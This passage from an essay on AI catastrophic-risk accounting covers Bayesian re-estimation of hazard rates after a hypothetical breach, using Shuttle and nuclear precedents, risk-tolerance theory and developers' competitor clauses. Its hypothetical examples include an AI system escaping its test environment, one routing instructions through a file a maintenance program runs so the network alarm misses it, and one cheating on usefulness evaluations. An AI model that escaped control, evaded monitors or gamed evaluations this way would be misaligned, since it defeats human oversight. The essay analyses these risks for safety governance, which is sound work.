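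The averages also don't show how uncertain the rate is. Before the breach, the analysts were 90% sure that the true rate lay between 0.005 and 0.30 breaches a year. Afterwards, the range was 0.025 to 0.34. The top hardly moved but the bottom rose fivefold, so the developer has mostly learned that serious breaches happen more often than once in two centuries.

How far the estimate moves depends heavily on the weight of the earlier evidence. In each row below, the analysts started with 0.1 breaches a year and then saw one in four years:

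| Weight of the original estimate | New breach rate | New hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years of watching | 0.106 a year | 0.21% a year |
| 10 years of watching | 0.143 a year | 0.28% a year |
| 1 year of watching | 0.220 a year | 0.43% a year |

The analysts need to write down the weight of their estimate when they make it, because after a breach people can choose whichever weight gives the answer they want. A developer that wants to carry on can claim that the original estimate rested on a great deal of evidence, while a critic can claim that it was a guess. For AI, the accurate entry is probably close to the bottom row.

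The nuclear industry has versions of this calculation. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) develops a Bayesian method for estimating how often reactor cores suffer damage, using data on which safeguards worked and which failed during recorded near-misses.

Applying the same idea to the alarm and the shutdown changes the result for AI too. Suppose the analysts gave the alarm's one-in-ten failure rate the weight of ten past trials, and the shutdown's one-in-five rate the weight of five. The alarm has now failed once more, so its estimated failure rate rises to 2/11, or 18%. The shutdown has worked once more, so its rate falls to 1/6, or 17%. Multiplying them gives a 3.0% chance that the next breach ends in catastrophe. The earlier estimate was 1.96% because it treated the whole breach as a single success and ignored the alarm's failure. With the new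 figure, the hazard rate comes to 0.43% a year.

### Restating the risk already counted

If the hazard rate was 0.28% a year, it was presumably 0.28% in the first four years as well. The 0.8% in the developer's account was only ever an estimate of the risk that people had borne, and the developer now has a better one. Restatement means recalculating the risk already booked for past exposure after re-estimating the hazard rate:

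4 years × 0.28% = 1.12%

That leaves an allowance of 0.88%, which covers about 3.1 more years at the new rate, but the programme has six years left. To finish within the tolerance, the developer would have to cut the hazard rate to about 0.15% a year, roughly half the new estimate.

A developer might apply the new rate to future years but leave the past entries unchanged. It would then have 1.2% left, enough for 4.3 years. By the end of that period, it would have exposed people to a total risk of 2.3% by its own best estimate, more than the society agreed to.

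After three non-catastrophic breaches in four years, the estimated breach rate rises to 4/14, or 0.286 a year, and the conditional probability falls to 1/53. The hazard rate is then 0.54% a year, and the restated risk for the first four years is 2.16%. On these figures, the programme used up its allowance three or four months before the end of the fourth year. Nobody broke a rule at the time, because the account showed plenty of allowance left. A developer that plans to use all of its allowance therefore risks exceeding it.

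Restatement can also work in the developer's favour. After four years without a breach, the hazard rate of 0.14% would reduce the 0.8% already counted to 0.57%. This is legitimate as long as the developer follows the same procedure when the evidence points to a higher rate. The developer still counts the risk from the quiet years, at the rate the evidence now supports, rather than erasing it because people survived.

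The new rate should apply only to the period in which the old one was wrong. Suppose the developer replaced its AI systems with much more capable ones at the start of the fourth year, and the analysts decide that the three earlier years are irrelevant to the new systems. That leaves one breach in one relevant year, so the breach rate becomes 2/11, or 0.18 a year, and the hazard rate becomes 0.36% a year. If the analysts leave the first three years at 0.2% each, the restated total is 0.96%. This is lower than under the simple restatement, but the remaining 1.04% covers only 2.9 years, because each future year uses more of the allowance.

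Johnson and Rasmuson propose something close to restatement for reactors. Their retrospective measure is the probability that at least one core-damage accident would occur in a given period, based on the precursors recorded.

### Why the same breach is bad news and good news

The breach raised the estimated frequency of breaches but lowered the estimated chance that a breach ends in catastrophe. An engineer could reasonably cite it as evidence that the safeguards work, and a colleague could reasonably cite it as evidence that the system keeps getting out.

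Organisations handle this badly when they have to settle on a single interpretation. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations interpret rare events in their history. It describes how they balance the need to agree on an interpretation against the need to get it right, and finds no method that guarantees either. Keeping separate numbers for frequency and escalation removes some of the pressure to agree, because the engineer and the colleague don't have to decide which of them the breach proves right.

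Each near-miss that passes without catastrophe lowers the estimated probability that a breach ends in one, contrary to the common intuition that luck must be running out and the next near-miss will be more dangerous. Suppose analysts are unsure whether one breach in five ends in catastrophe or only one in fifty. Twenty breaches without a catastrophe would have a 1.2% chance at the higher rate and a 67% chance at the lower, so they favour the lower rate by a factor of about 58. Anyone who gave each of those twenty a one-in-five chance of catastrophe should start to doubt that figure, since the breaches were probably not such near misses.

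The overall hazard can still rise, because twenty breaches are also evidence that breaches are common. In the running example, ten survived breaches in four years would lower the conditional probability from 2% to 1.7% but raise the hazard rate to 1.3% a year. Fifty would lower the conditional probability to 1% and raise the hazard rate to 3.6% a year, though each further breach adds less to the rate than the one before.

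If survived breaches occur about as often as the analysts expected, the estimated hazard rate goes down slightly. One breach in ten years, the expected number, would leave the breach rate at 0.1 a year and lower the hazard rate to 0.196%. This agrees with the surprise test, under which a near-miss is no reason to raise the estimate if the model predicted both the near-miss and its outcome.

### When survival is poor evidence of safety

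The reassuring half of this argument treats each breach as a separate draw from the same urn. Three things can make that assumption false.

Frequent breaches and failed safeguards may have a common cause. Gnoni and colleagues note that near-misses and accidents share many of their causes, which is why near-misses are investigated. A developer that rushes its work may build both leaky test environments and unreliable alarms, so a breach is also evidence that the alarms are unreliable.

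To see how much this matters, suppose the analysts think the developer is one of two kinds. A careful developer has a breach every twenty years, and one breach in 200 ends in catastrophe. A careless one has a breach every two years, and 3.2% of them end in catastrophe. The analysts put the chance that theirs is careless at one in nine. These figures average out to the same 0.1 breaches a year, 2% conditional probability and 0.2% hazard rate as before, but the updates are very different:

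| After four years with | Conditional probability, separate causes | Conditional probability, common cause | Hazard rate, separate causes | Hazard rate, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survived breach | 1.96% | 2.3% | 0.28% a year | 0.29% a year |
| Three survived breaches | 1.89% | 3.2% | 0.54% a year | 1.5% a year |

If the near-misses have a common cause, three lucky escapes make the next breach look more dangerous, because the analysts are now 95% sure that the developer is careless. People who feel that luck is running out can be right to expect more danger when near-misses are evidence about the organisation, although past good luck does not itself make future good luck less likely.

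Survival is also weak evidence when investigators can see what it depended on. Suppose they find that the escaped AI system chose at random between two servers, and that the other one would have let it cause mass casualties. The breach then had a one-in-two chance of ending in catastrophe, so it would be unreasonable to record it as a full success. A rough fix is to record half a catastrophe and half a success, which raises the conditional probability of catastrophe from 2% to 2.9%. Recording a full success is fair if a tested safeguard stopped the breach as its designers intended and would do so again.

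Finally, the system may change between events. A safeguard that stopped last year's AI system may be useless against a successor that can recognise and avoid it. Analysts can give old evidence less weight, but how much less depends on their own judgement of how similar the systems are. Because developers replace AI systems so often, a long record of survived breaches probably deserves much less weight than the same record from a fleet of nuclear reactors.

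### Repairing a model that lacked the path

All of these calculations change numbers in a model whose structure stays the same. Sometimes a near-miss reveals that the structure was wrong.

Suppose investigators find that the AI system got its instructions run on outside computers without breaking through the test environment's defences, by leaving them in a file that a maintenance program later opened and ran there. The analysts' model did not include this path, so it assigned the event a probability of zero. Raising the rate of ordinary breaches from 0.1 to 0.143 would be the wrong correction, because the alarm monitors network traffic and would not have detected the file.

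The analysts have to add the path, estimate how often it opens, and check whether each existing safeguard has any effect on it. Say they conclude that such an escape was likely once in twenty years and that, without the alarm, one in ten would have ended in catastrophe. The path then added 0.5% a year to the original 0.2%, so the restated risk for four years is 2.8%. The engineers can close the path in an afternoon by stopping the maintenance program from running files. The future hazard rate then drops back to roughly 0.2% a year, but the 2.8% still counts against the allowance, so a developer can make a system safer with a quick repair and still have no allowance left to run it.

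Analysts should also ask why they missed the path and what else they missed for the same reason. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, describes how the petroleum industry does this. The industry separates known risks, which have been documented and either accepted or planned for, from unknown ones, and its near-miss investigators deliberately try to turn unknown risks into known ones. Collman and colleagues complain that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly guard against dangers already identified and make no allowance for any that were missed.

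A software fault on the Space Shuttle shows the difference between fixing one error and repairing the model. In September 1981, astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary flight computers froze. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, explains that a piece of software had restarted before finishing its first run, which could happen only if the third engine failed within about 1.5 seconds of the second engine. The backup system took over in the simulator, but the Shuttle had already flown once with the same fault.

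The programmers fixed the error and kept finding others. At the time of the Challenger accident in 1986, the software still contained more than 300 errors that people would discover over the next 25 years, most of them harmless to the crew. Orr's analysis eventually led NASA to add flight software to its risk model as a cause of losing a Shuttle. NASA then estimated the risk of losing the Shuttle to software on the first flight at 1 in 600, the seventh-largest risk on the list.

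### The Space Shuttle's risk, flight by flight

NASA has carried out the best-documented restatement of a catastrophic risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the risk model NASA had at the end of the Shuttle programme to calculate the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at important points in the previous thirty years, starting with the first flight. The model included what engineers had learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and NASA adjusted it to match the design that flew at each point.

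The restated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight, in 1981, and 1 in 90 by the 133rd mission, in 2011. Hamlin found that it had changed in steps instead of falling a little with each flight, and that it had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett give the size of the later steps in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

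Earlier estimates had ranged widely. Benjamin and colleagues report that a consulting firm put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in 1982, relying on engineering judgement. A year later, another analyst, R. K. Weatherwax, used more data and got about 1 in 35. The surprise test shows how each figure fared when Challenger broke up on the 25th flight:

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
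|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 35 | 52% |
| 1 in 12 (restated) | 89% |

The Challenger accident was strong evidence against the 1982 estimate but no evidence against Weatherwax's. An organisation that had believed Weatherwax's estimate would have had good reason to grieve and to find the cause, but no reason to raise its overall risk estimate.

However, the flight record cannot confirm the restated figure. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper summary of the NASA study that gave slightly different numbers, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At 1 in 10, the expected number of losses in 25 flights is two or three, and NASA had one. The chance of one loss or none was 27%, so the record is compatible with the restated risk, though it fits 1 in 35 somewhat better.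 The case for the higher figure comes from engineering knowledge about how the boosters and the foam behaved.

If NASA had tracked its cumulative risk using the 1982 figure of 1 in 1,000 per flight, the total would have reached 2.5% by Challenger's last flight. At the revised figure of 1 in 10, the chance of losing at least one crew over those flights was 93%. Pearlman quotes the Shuttle's programme manager as saying there was "no way to know at the time". That is true of the exact number, but Weatherwax had produced an estimate within a factor of three or four of it before Challenger's last flight.

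NASA drew false reassurance about foam damage as well as the damaged O-ring seals. According to Benjamin and colleagues, people knew before the Columbia accident that foam from the tank could damage the vehicle, but earlier successes led them to underestimate the risk. NASA had also failed to check its models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. The argument from survival failed here because the next flight could differ from the ones that had come back.

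### Leaving room for what analysts have missed

Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of the Shuttle's risk could have been calculated in advance. They removed from the restated figures what NASA had learned only from the two accidents. Just before Challenger, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. In the late 1990s, it was still about three times what an assessment at that time would have found.

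The risk of nuclear power was similarly underestimated. The first large study of reactor risk predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world had three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one, or about one per 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Over the first 4,000 reactor-years, the rate was ten times the prediction. Only Fukushima followed a path that the analysts had considered. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered.

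They suggest adding a margin for risks that analysts don't know about or don't take seriously enough, expressed as a multiple of the known risk. Under the guidelines in their 2014 conference version, a system that has been used at least 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off needs no margin. A new system built from familiar parts, without much time pressure, needs a margin about equal to the known risk. For new technology built under significant time pressure, by an organisation that cares at least as much about cost or schedule as about safety, the margin is about four times the known risk, and in extreme cases it can reach nine times. The third description comes closest to an AI developer racing its competitors, but most of the data come from rockets, so these multiples are a rough guide at best.

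Adding a margin of four times the modelled risk would raise the running example's estimate from 0.2% to 1% a year, and the 2% allowance would last two years instead of ten. The extra 0.8% would cover paths the analysts hadn't thought of. If a breach then revealed one with a risk of 0.5% a year, they could move that amount from the margin into the model and leave the total at 1%. Without a margin, every newly discovered path raises the estimate, and an estimate that only ever rises was too optimistic at the start.

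### Whether anyone can update a number this uncertain

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to reject most of these figures even as starting points for an update. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their argument applies to any AI catastrophe that has never happened.

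They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by past cases, by a trusted theory, or by the forecaster's own judgement. Past cases work for car insurance, but there are none for AI catastrophe. Theory works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, but AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median was 3% for the experts and 0.38% for people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

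A forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of rare events are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, some by a factor of thousands. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, because they could never justify doing so to the people affected.

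If the true risk could be 0.02% or 20%, a 2% estimate cannot show whether a programme is within a 2% risk tolerance.

Re-estimation requires less information, because analysts can often support the direction and rough size of a change in the hazard rate when they cannot support its level. The hazard rate is the rate of serious breaches multiplied by the probability that a breach ends in catastrophe. The objection applies mainly to that probability, since serious breaches do happen and people can count them. If the breach rate turns out to be 43% higher than the analysts thought, the hazard rate is also 43% higher, whether one breach in five ends in catastrophe or one in 5,000, provided that the breach hasn't changed what people should think about that probability.

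Even a rough estimate of how much the risk has changed can matter for decisions. A 40% rise in the estimated risk gives a regulator reason to demand better safeguards if it thought the programme barely acceptable before the breach, on whatever grounds, but not if it thought the risk was a thousandth of what society would accept. The regulator still needs some idea of how far the risk was below the acceptable level, but that requires much less than knowing an exact probability.

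This estimate is very rough, because the same single breach raised the hazard rate by 4% or by 116%, depending on how much weight the analysts' original figure carried. If breaches and failed safeguards share a cause, the conditional probability rises with the breach rate instead of cancelling out, so a calculation that holds it fixed will understate the change.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this kind of reasoning. They accept forecasts of well-defined events that are not so rare, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. Collman and colleagues go further, holding that sound engineering requires people to quantify their uncertainty, even with a guess, and update the number as they learn more. A developer that never wrote down an expected breach rate cannot apply the surprise test, because it has no prediction for the breach to contradict. NASA went without such numbers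 for years. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, told IEEE Spectrum that "Statistics don't count for anything" (*The Challenger Disaster*, 1989), and the magazine argued that this attitude contributed to the loss of Challenger.

The reply doesn't solve the problem with restatement, however, because an allowance is an absolute quantity. If the conditional probability could be anywhere from one in 5,000 to one in five, the restated risk for the first four years is between 0.01% and 11%. The developer can tell the public that it has probably exposed them to about 40% more risk than it had counted, but not whether the total exceeded the 2% they agreed to.

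## Lowering the level of risk that society accepts

Counting risk as used and re-estimating the hazard rate both leave the society's 2% tolerance where it was. After the breach, however, the people entitled to set that tolerance might decide that 2% is too much. Suppose they cut it to 1% and keep the analysts' original estimate of 0.2% a year:

1.0% tolerance − 0.8% already booked = 0.2% left

This covers one more year, but the programme has six left. To finish on schedule, the developer would have to cut the hazard rate to about 0.03% a year, a sixth of the present rate.

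People who want to accept half as much risk from now on may mean a smaller cut than the 1% limit, which covers all ten years, including the four that have passed. If the society halved only the risk still to come, the developer would keep 0.6% of its remaining 1.2%, enough for three years, and the total over the programme would be 1.4%. Cutting the ten-year total can also put a developer over the new limit even though it always kept to the old one, as would happen here if the society chose 0.5%.

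### The case that a breach is irrelevant to the limit

In standard decision theory, an event that changes the probability of a catastrophe gives no reason to change what probability is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the best-known version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage separated outcomes, the good and bad things that can happen to someone, from states of the world, the facts that the person is unsure about and cannot control. People have desires about outcomes and beliefs about states. One of his axioms, state neutrality, requires that learning which state is actual does not change how someone ranks the outcomes. The value of an action is the average of how good its outcome would be in each state, weighted by the probability of that state.

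A society can work out a tolerance this way. Suppose it gives the ten-year programme a value of 1 if all goes well and −49 if it ends in catastrophe, and gives a value of 0 to having no programme. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of the programme is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 49 = 1 − 50p

This is positive when p is below one in fifty, so the tolerance is 2%. In general:

tolerance = benefit ÷ (benefit + loss)

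This formula does not include the analysts' estimate. If the breach shows that a catastrophe is more probable than they thought, the society should compare a higher estimate with the same 2% tolerance. Lowering the tolerance as well because of that evidence would count it twice. At the re-estimated hazard rate of 0.28% a year, the developer has used 1.12% and has 0.88% left. If the tolerance were 1%, the developer would have to stop immediately.

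Economists and political scientists usually assume that a rational person's fundamental preferences are fixed, as Dietrich and List (2011) describe in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*. Under this assumption, a rational person who changes their mind about a policy does so because they have learned something about its consequences.

The argument is right about probability, so a good reason for lowering the tolerance has to come from something else the breach reveals. Five things could provide such a reason, and most of them correct a factual assumption behind the tolerance without changing the society's values.

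### Confidence that the risk is under control

Society may attach conditions to the risks it accepts. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes such conditions in its definition of "tolerable" risk. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with to gain certain benefits, in the confidence that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Individuals may still object. People who tolerate a risk also expect those in charge to assess it on the best available evidence, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it from time to time.

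A near-miss can destroy that confidence. Suppose investigators find that nobody had tested the alarm for two years. The society may withdraw its permission even though it would still accept a 2% risk from a programme that tested its alarms. Once the developer shows that it has regained control, the 2% tolerance applies again. Lost confidence is therefore a better reason for suspending the programme than for permanently cutting the tolerance to 1%.

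Confidence is in large part a belief about probability, since a developer that neglects its alarms is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and re-estimation deals with that part. A defender of the standard theory could answer that confidence is nothing more than this, but the way a risk arises can matter apart from its size. HSE's example is domestic gas, which killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain in the second half of the 1990s. That was below the one in a million that HSE uses as a guide to what is broadly acceptable, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some incidents happened when landlords avoided the cost of simple safety checks and left their tenants to bear the danger.

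People can also lose confidence for bad reasons. HSE warns that after an event that causes wide concern, the public may stop trusting the company, the regulator and the government, even if the event was very improbable and the precautions were very good. In the running example, the analysts predicted one breach every ten years, and society agreed to that. If people lose confidence merely because one happened, the developer owes them an explanation, with evidence that the remaining safeguards worked, but the tolerance can stay at 2%.

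### Harm that is worse or harder to undo

The breach may show that a catastrophe would be worse than people assumed. Suppose the society agreed to a 2% risk because it believed the developer could shut down an escaped AI system within hours, which would limit the number of deaths. Then copies of the system survive on outside computers for weeks. If the loss would be twice as large as the society thought, the formula gives an accepted risk of 1 ÷ 99, or about 1%.

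The society lowers its tolerance without changing its values. It still gives each death the same weight, but it has learned that a catastrophe could cause more deaths than it assumed when it set the tolerance. It could equally well keep 2% for the catastrophe it originally had in mind and set a separate, lower tolerance for a catastrophe that nobody can stop.

The same reasoning can also raise a society's tolerance for risk. If the breach shows that hospitals and power companies would recover from such an attack within a day, the loss would be smaller than assumed, so the acceptable probability is higher. A society that recalculates its tolerance only after alarming discoveries will end up with a lower one than its values support.

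### Smaller benefits and cheaper precautions

Suppose investigators also find that the AI system had cheated on the tasks that the developer used to measure its usefulness, and that the programme is worth half what the society believed. The formula again gives about 1% (0.5 ÷ 49.5). Here too, the society has corrected a factual belief without changing its values.

Cheaper precautions work differently because they add an option, whereas the formula compares the programme only with having no programme. Suppose a second monitoring system would cut the risk over ten years from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, or half the benefit of the whole programme. If everyone thinks the system would cost 0.6, the society is right to do without it. If engineers repairing the damage discover that it would cost only 0.1, running the programme without it becomes a mistake, even though a 2%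 risk would be tolerable if there were no alternative.

HSE expects companies to keep reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. As precautions become cheaper, the risk a company is allowed to run falls, even though the upper limit on tolerable risk stays the same.

HSE's advice on building near chemical plants shows how much cost can affect the level of risk it accepts. HSE advises against most significant new housing where a resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Its general upper limit for risks that existing activities impose on the public is ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt homes is relatively cheap, whereas making existing developments safer is expensive. By the same reasoning, a regulator could set a stricter limit for an AI system that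 its developer has not yet released than for one that hospitals already depend on.

### A limit that nobody was entitled to set

HSE can say where its limit for large accidents came from. In the running example, the society permitted the programme. But with real AI systems, a near-miss may lead people to ask who agreed to the risk, and they may find that only the company did.

HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the risk to people living around the installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods. The ministers were answerable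 to the people at risk, even if one disagrees with their judgement.

One in 5,000 is 0.02% a year. The society in the running example tolerates 2% over ten years, which is ten times as much per year, for a catastrophe that would probably kill far more than 50 people. HSE warns that its figure may not suit very different kinds of danger, such as a burst dam, so the comparison does not prove that the society's figure is too high, but it is a reason to ask how that figure was chosen.

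If a company's managers chose the 2% figure, society has no tolerance of its own to lower. It has to set one for the first time, and after weighing the benefits it could accept a risk above or below 2%. The company's lack of authority is a reason to reopen the question, but it does not favour any particular answer. This reason was just as strong before the breach, which only drew attention to it.

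### A danger that people could not picture

Some people might accept a 2% risk of "mass casualties" when they read the phrase in a document, then change their minds after watching engineers spend two days trying to shut down an escaped AI system. They may have learned nothing new about how likely the catastrophe is or how many people it would kill.

People have long disagreed about whether such a change can be rational. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the economist Gary Becker's idea that fixed and universal tastes can explain all behaviour, and compares three models. In the first, preferences change only because information changes. In the second, people may also revise the prior beliefs they use to interpret information, but their fundamental desires stay fixed. The desires themselves can change only in the third and most general model.

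Dietrich and List offer a model of how that could happen. Options differ along many dimensions, but only some are "motivationally salient", meaning that they affect what the person wants. The person values an option by adding up its value on the salient dimensions alone. Dietrich and List give the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. Information he gained from the crash does not seem a satisfactory explanation on its own. In their model, a dimension that he could always have cared about has become salient.

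In the running example, the society might originally have considered only economic benefits, worth 1, and deaths, worth −49. After the breach, it also counts people losing control of their own power stations and hospitals, worth another −49. Its tolerance falls to 1 ÷ 99, or about 1%, while its factual beliefs stay the same. Of the five reasons for a lower tolerance, this is the only one that changes the society's values.

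Dietrich and List show that such changes can follow a consistent pattern, but not that the later preferences are better. In their model, a dimension can also stop affecting someone's preferences, as when a poor person becomes rich and no longer cares about poverty, despite knowing just as much about it. Public concern about loss of control could fade in the same way, and the accepted risk would rise again. The society therefore needs some reason to think that it judges better when it has the danger in mind. It could partially check this by making the benefits equally vivid. Someone who has watched footage of the breach could also meet a patient whose treatment was discovered by the programme, and then say whether 1% still seems right.

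After a near-miss, some people say that no chance of mass casualties is acceptable. This conflicts with continuity, another standard axiom, which implies that even a terrible outcome is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is low enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Some people still find continuity unreasonable. A society that rejected it in this case would have had to refuse the programme from the start, whether or not a breach occurred.

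### Accidents as signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues explained why public reactions to an accident often seem out of proportion to the damage. People treat an accident as a signal, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes future accidents seem more likely and more serious than people had assumed. The reaction also depends on whether people think incompetent managers caused the accident. Slovic's group therefore objected to models that judged an accident's social impact only by the number of deaths.

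On this account, much of what looks like a fall in tolerance is a higher estimate of the risk. Someone who protests against the AI programme after the breach may still be willing to bear a 2% risk, but no longer believe that the programme's risk is only 2%. The protester may well be right, because incompetent managers are likely to have left other weaknesses. Lowering the tolerance would not answer the protest, since the protester wants an estimate from someone trustworthy. Experts can also tighten a limit because their estimate of the risk has risen, as they did with radiation dose limits in 1990.

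People can also misread the signal. HSE says that heavy coverage, quarrelling experts and loaded language can make air travel seem more dangerous after a crash. In one study by Slovic's group, people judged that accidents and diseases killed about the same number of people, when diseases killed about fifteen times as many. Deaths that are easy to remember seem common, and a month of news coverage would make a breach very easy to remember.

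### The case for leaving the limit alone

Limits that a government tightens in alarm are hard to loosen. An official who restores the old limit can expect blame if there is another accident and little credit for the benefits if the programme runs safely. If a society halved its 2% tolerance after every serious breach and never raised it again, the tolerance would be about 0.06% after five breaches, even if the society had learned nothing new from them about the benefits or the harm.

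A tolerance that changes after every event also stops working as a limit. If breaches occur at an average rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 63%. A society that would cut its tolerance from 2% to 1% as soon as a breach occurred accepted 2% only on condition that there was no breach, even though it considered one likely. If it can foresee wanting 1% after an ordinary breach, it should explain why it does not want 1% now.

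This argument applies fully when the society learns only that a breach happened, but not when the breach reveals something the society could not have foreseen, such as copies of the AI system that nobody can remove.

If every reported near-miss halves the accepted risk, the developer has a strong reason to report fewer of them, and analysts would then lose the data they need to re-estimate the risk. The limit may also rise over time. If public alarm is enough to lower it, ten quiet years and a struggling industry may be enough to raise it, so the people exposed would have no firm promise about the total risk.

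### Delay, stated reasons and review dates

A regulator can suspend the programme at once, because a suspension doesn't need a new tolerance, and then review the tolerance slowly, starting some months later. HSE took about two years over its own framework. It published a discussion document in May 1999, received more than 150 responses and issued the revised version in 2001. According to HSE (2025), it is now republishing the framework on its website and does not intend to change the principles.

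Delay makes the limit harder to lower, because public attention fades while companies that want the old limit keep lobbying for it. A temporary limit partly solves this problem. The society in the running example could cut its limit to 1% immediately and specify that it will return to 2% after nine months unless the responsible body votes to keep it at 1%. The lower limit leaves enough allowance for a year, so the programme could continue until the vote.

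Whoever changes the limit should also say what has changed to justify it. If the reason is that the harm would be twice as large as assumed, others can check that claim and raise the limit again if it is false. Later officials would have nothing to check if the only reason given were that the public is alarmed. Stating the reason would also show whether the authorities had already raised the risk estimate because of the same evidence.

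A review date gives people an occasion to check the limit. HSE treats periodic review as one of the conditions for tolerating a risk, and it accepts that standards and public expectations change. Scheduled reviews have an advantage over reviews that follow accidents, because some of them come after quiet years, when people are calmer and can consider raising the limit as well as lowering it.

### Who sets the limit for AI

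AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. California's law on frontier AI defines how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but sets no limit on how probable one may be.

Most proposals for an AI risk tolerance describe its form but don't give a number. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that developers define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Their sample threshold allowed an increase of at most "Y" percentage points in the probability that criminals use an AI system to cause "X" amount of economic damage. A year later, Campos and colleagues gave a number, 1% a year, but only in a fictional example.

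Touzet and colleagues then proposed that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance fixed in advance before certifying a system for deployment. They deliberately leave the choice of tolerance to policymakers and democratic deliberation. For the most severe risks, they want firm guarantees in addition to probabilities, as in the five industries they studied. They think this will require AI systems that engineers can verify are safe, which is not possible with today's systems.

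HSE's figure of one in 5,000 is more specific than anything AI developers have published. A legislature could start from it and debate how much lower the figure should be for an accident that could kill thousands.

### How competitor clauses raise the accepted risk

Several AI developers have written down circumstances in which they might accept more risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of these frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer, openly or by implication, to risk compared with competitors' models. In practice, a company could lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

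Anthropic and OpenAI explain this by saying that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one may not make the world much safer. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, would keep them more protective than the competitor's, and would announce the change.

The strength of the argument depends on how the catastrophe would happen. A terrorist who can already get help from a competitor's unguarded model may gain little from another one. But a company's own AI system can escape regardless of what its competitors have done, so the risks of escape add up. Suppose five developers each have a 0.04% chance a year of causing a catastrophe this way, or 0.2% altogether. If one drops its safeguards and its risk rises to 0.2%, the total rises to 0.36%. If the other four follow, the total reaches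 1% a year, even though each of the four can truthfully say that it is no more dangerous than its competitor.

Williams and colleagues add other objections. A company usually cannot see a competitor's safeguards in full, so it may wrongly conclude that they are weaker than its own. Accidental harms probably grow with the number of users, and criminals may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Small increases can also add up without anyone noticing. If companies accepted a 10% increase in risk eight times, the risk would more than double.

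A near-miss could start this process. A breach at one company may show its competitors that its safeguards are weak, and a competitor clause can then justify relaxing their own. An event that ought to have worried everyone would thus raise the accepted risk.

Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare systems, but it requires a new one to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

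Anthropic has widened the exception to its own restrictions over time. In 2023, it mentioned loosening them only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with the government. In October 2024, it extended the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it promised to press for regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, although its chief executive later called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace of development.

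A company in a close race might therefore accept a risk that it would have refused if it had no competitors. This may be reasonable if stopping would only let a more reckless company take the lead. But it also makes people's exposure to risk depend on how close the race is, which they have not agreed to and cannot control.

### Whether the public accepts less risk than before

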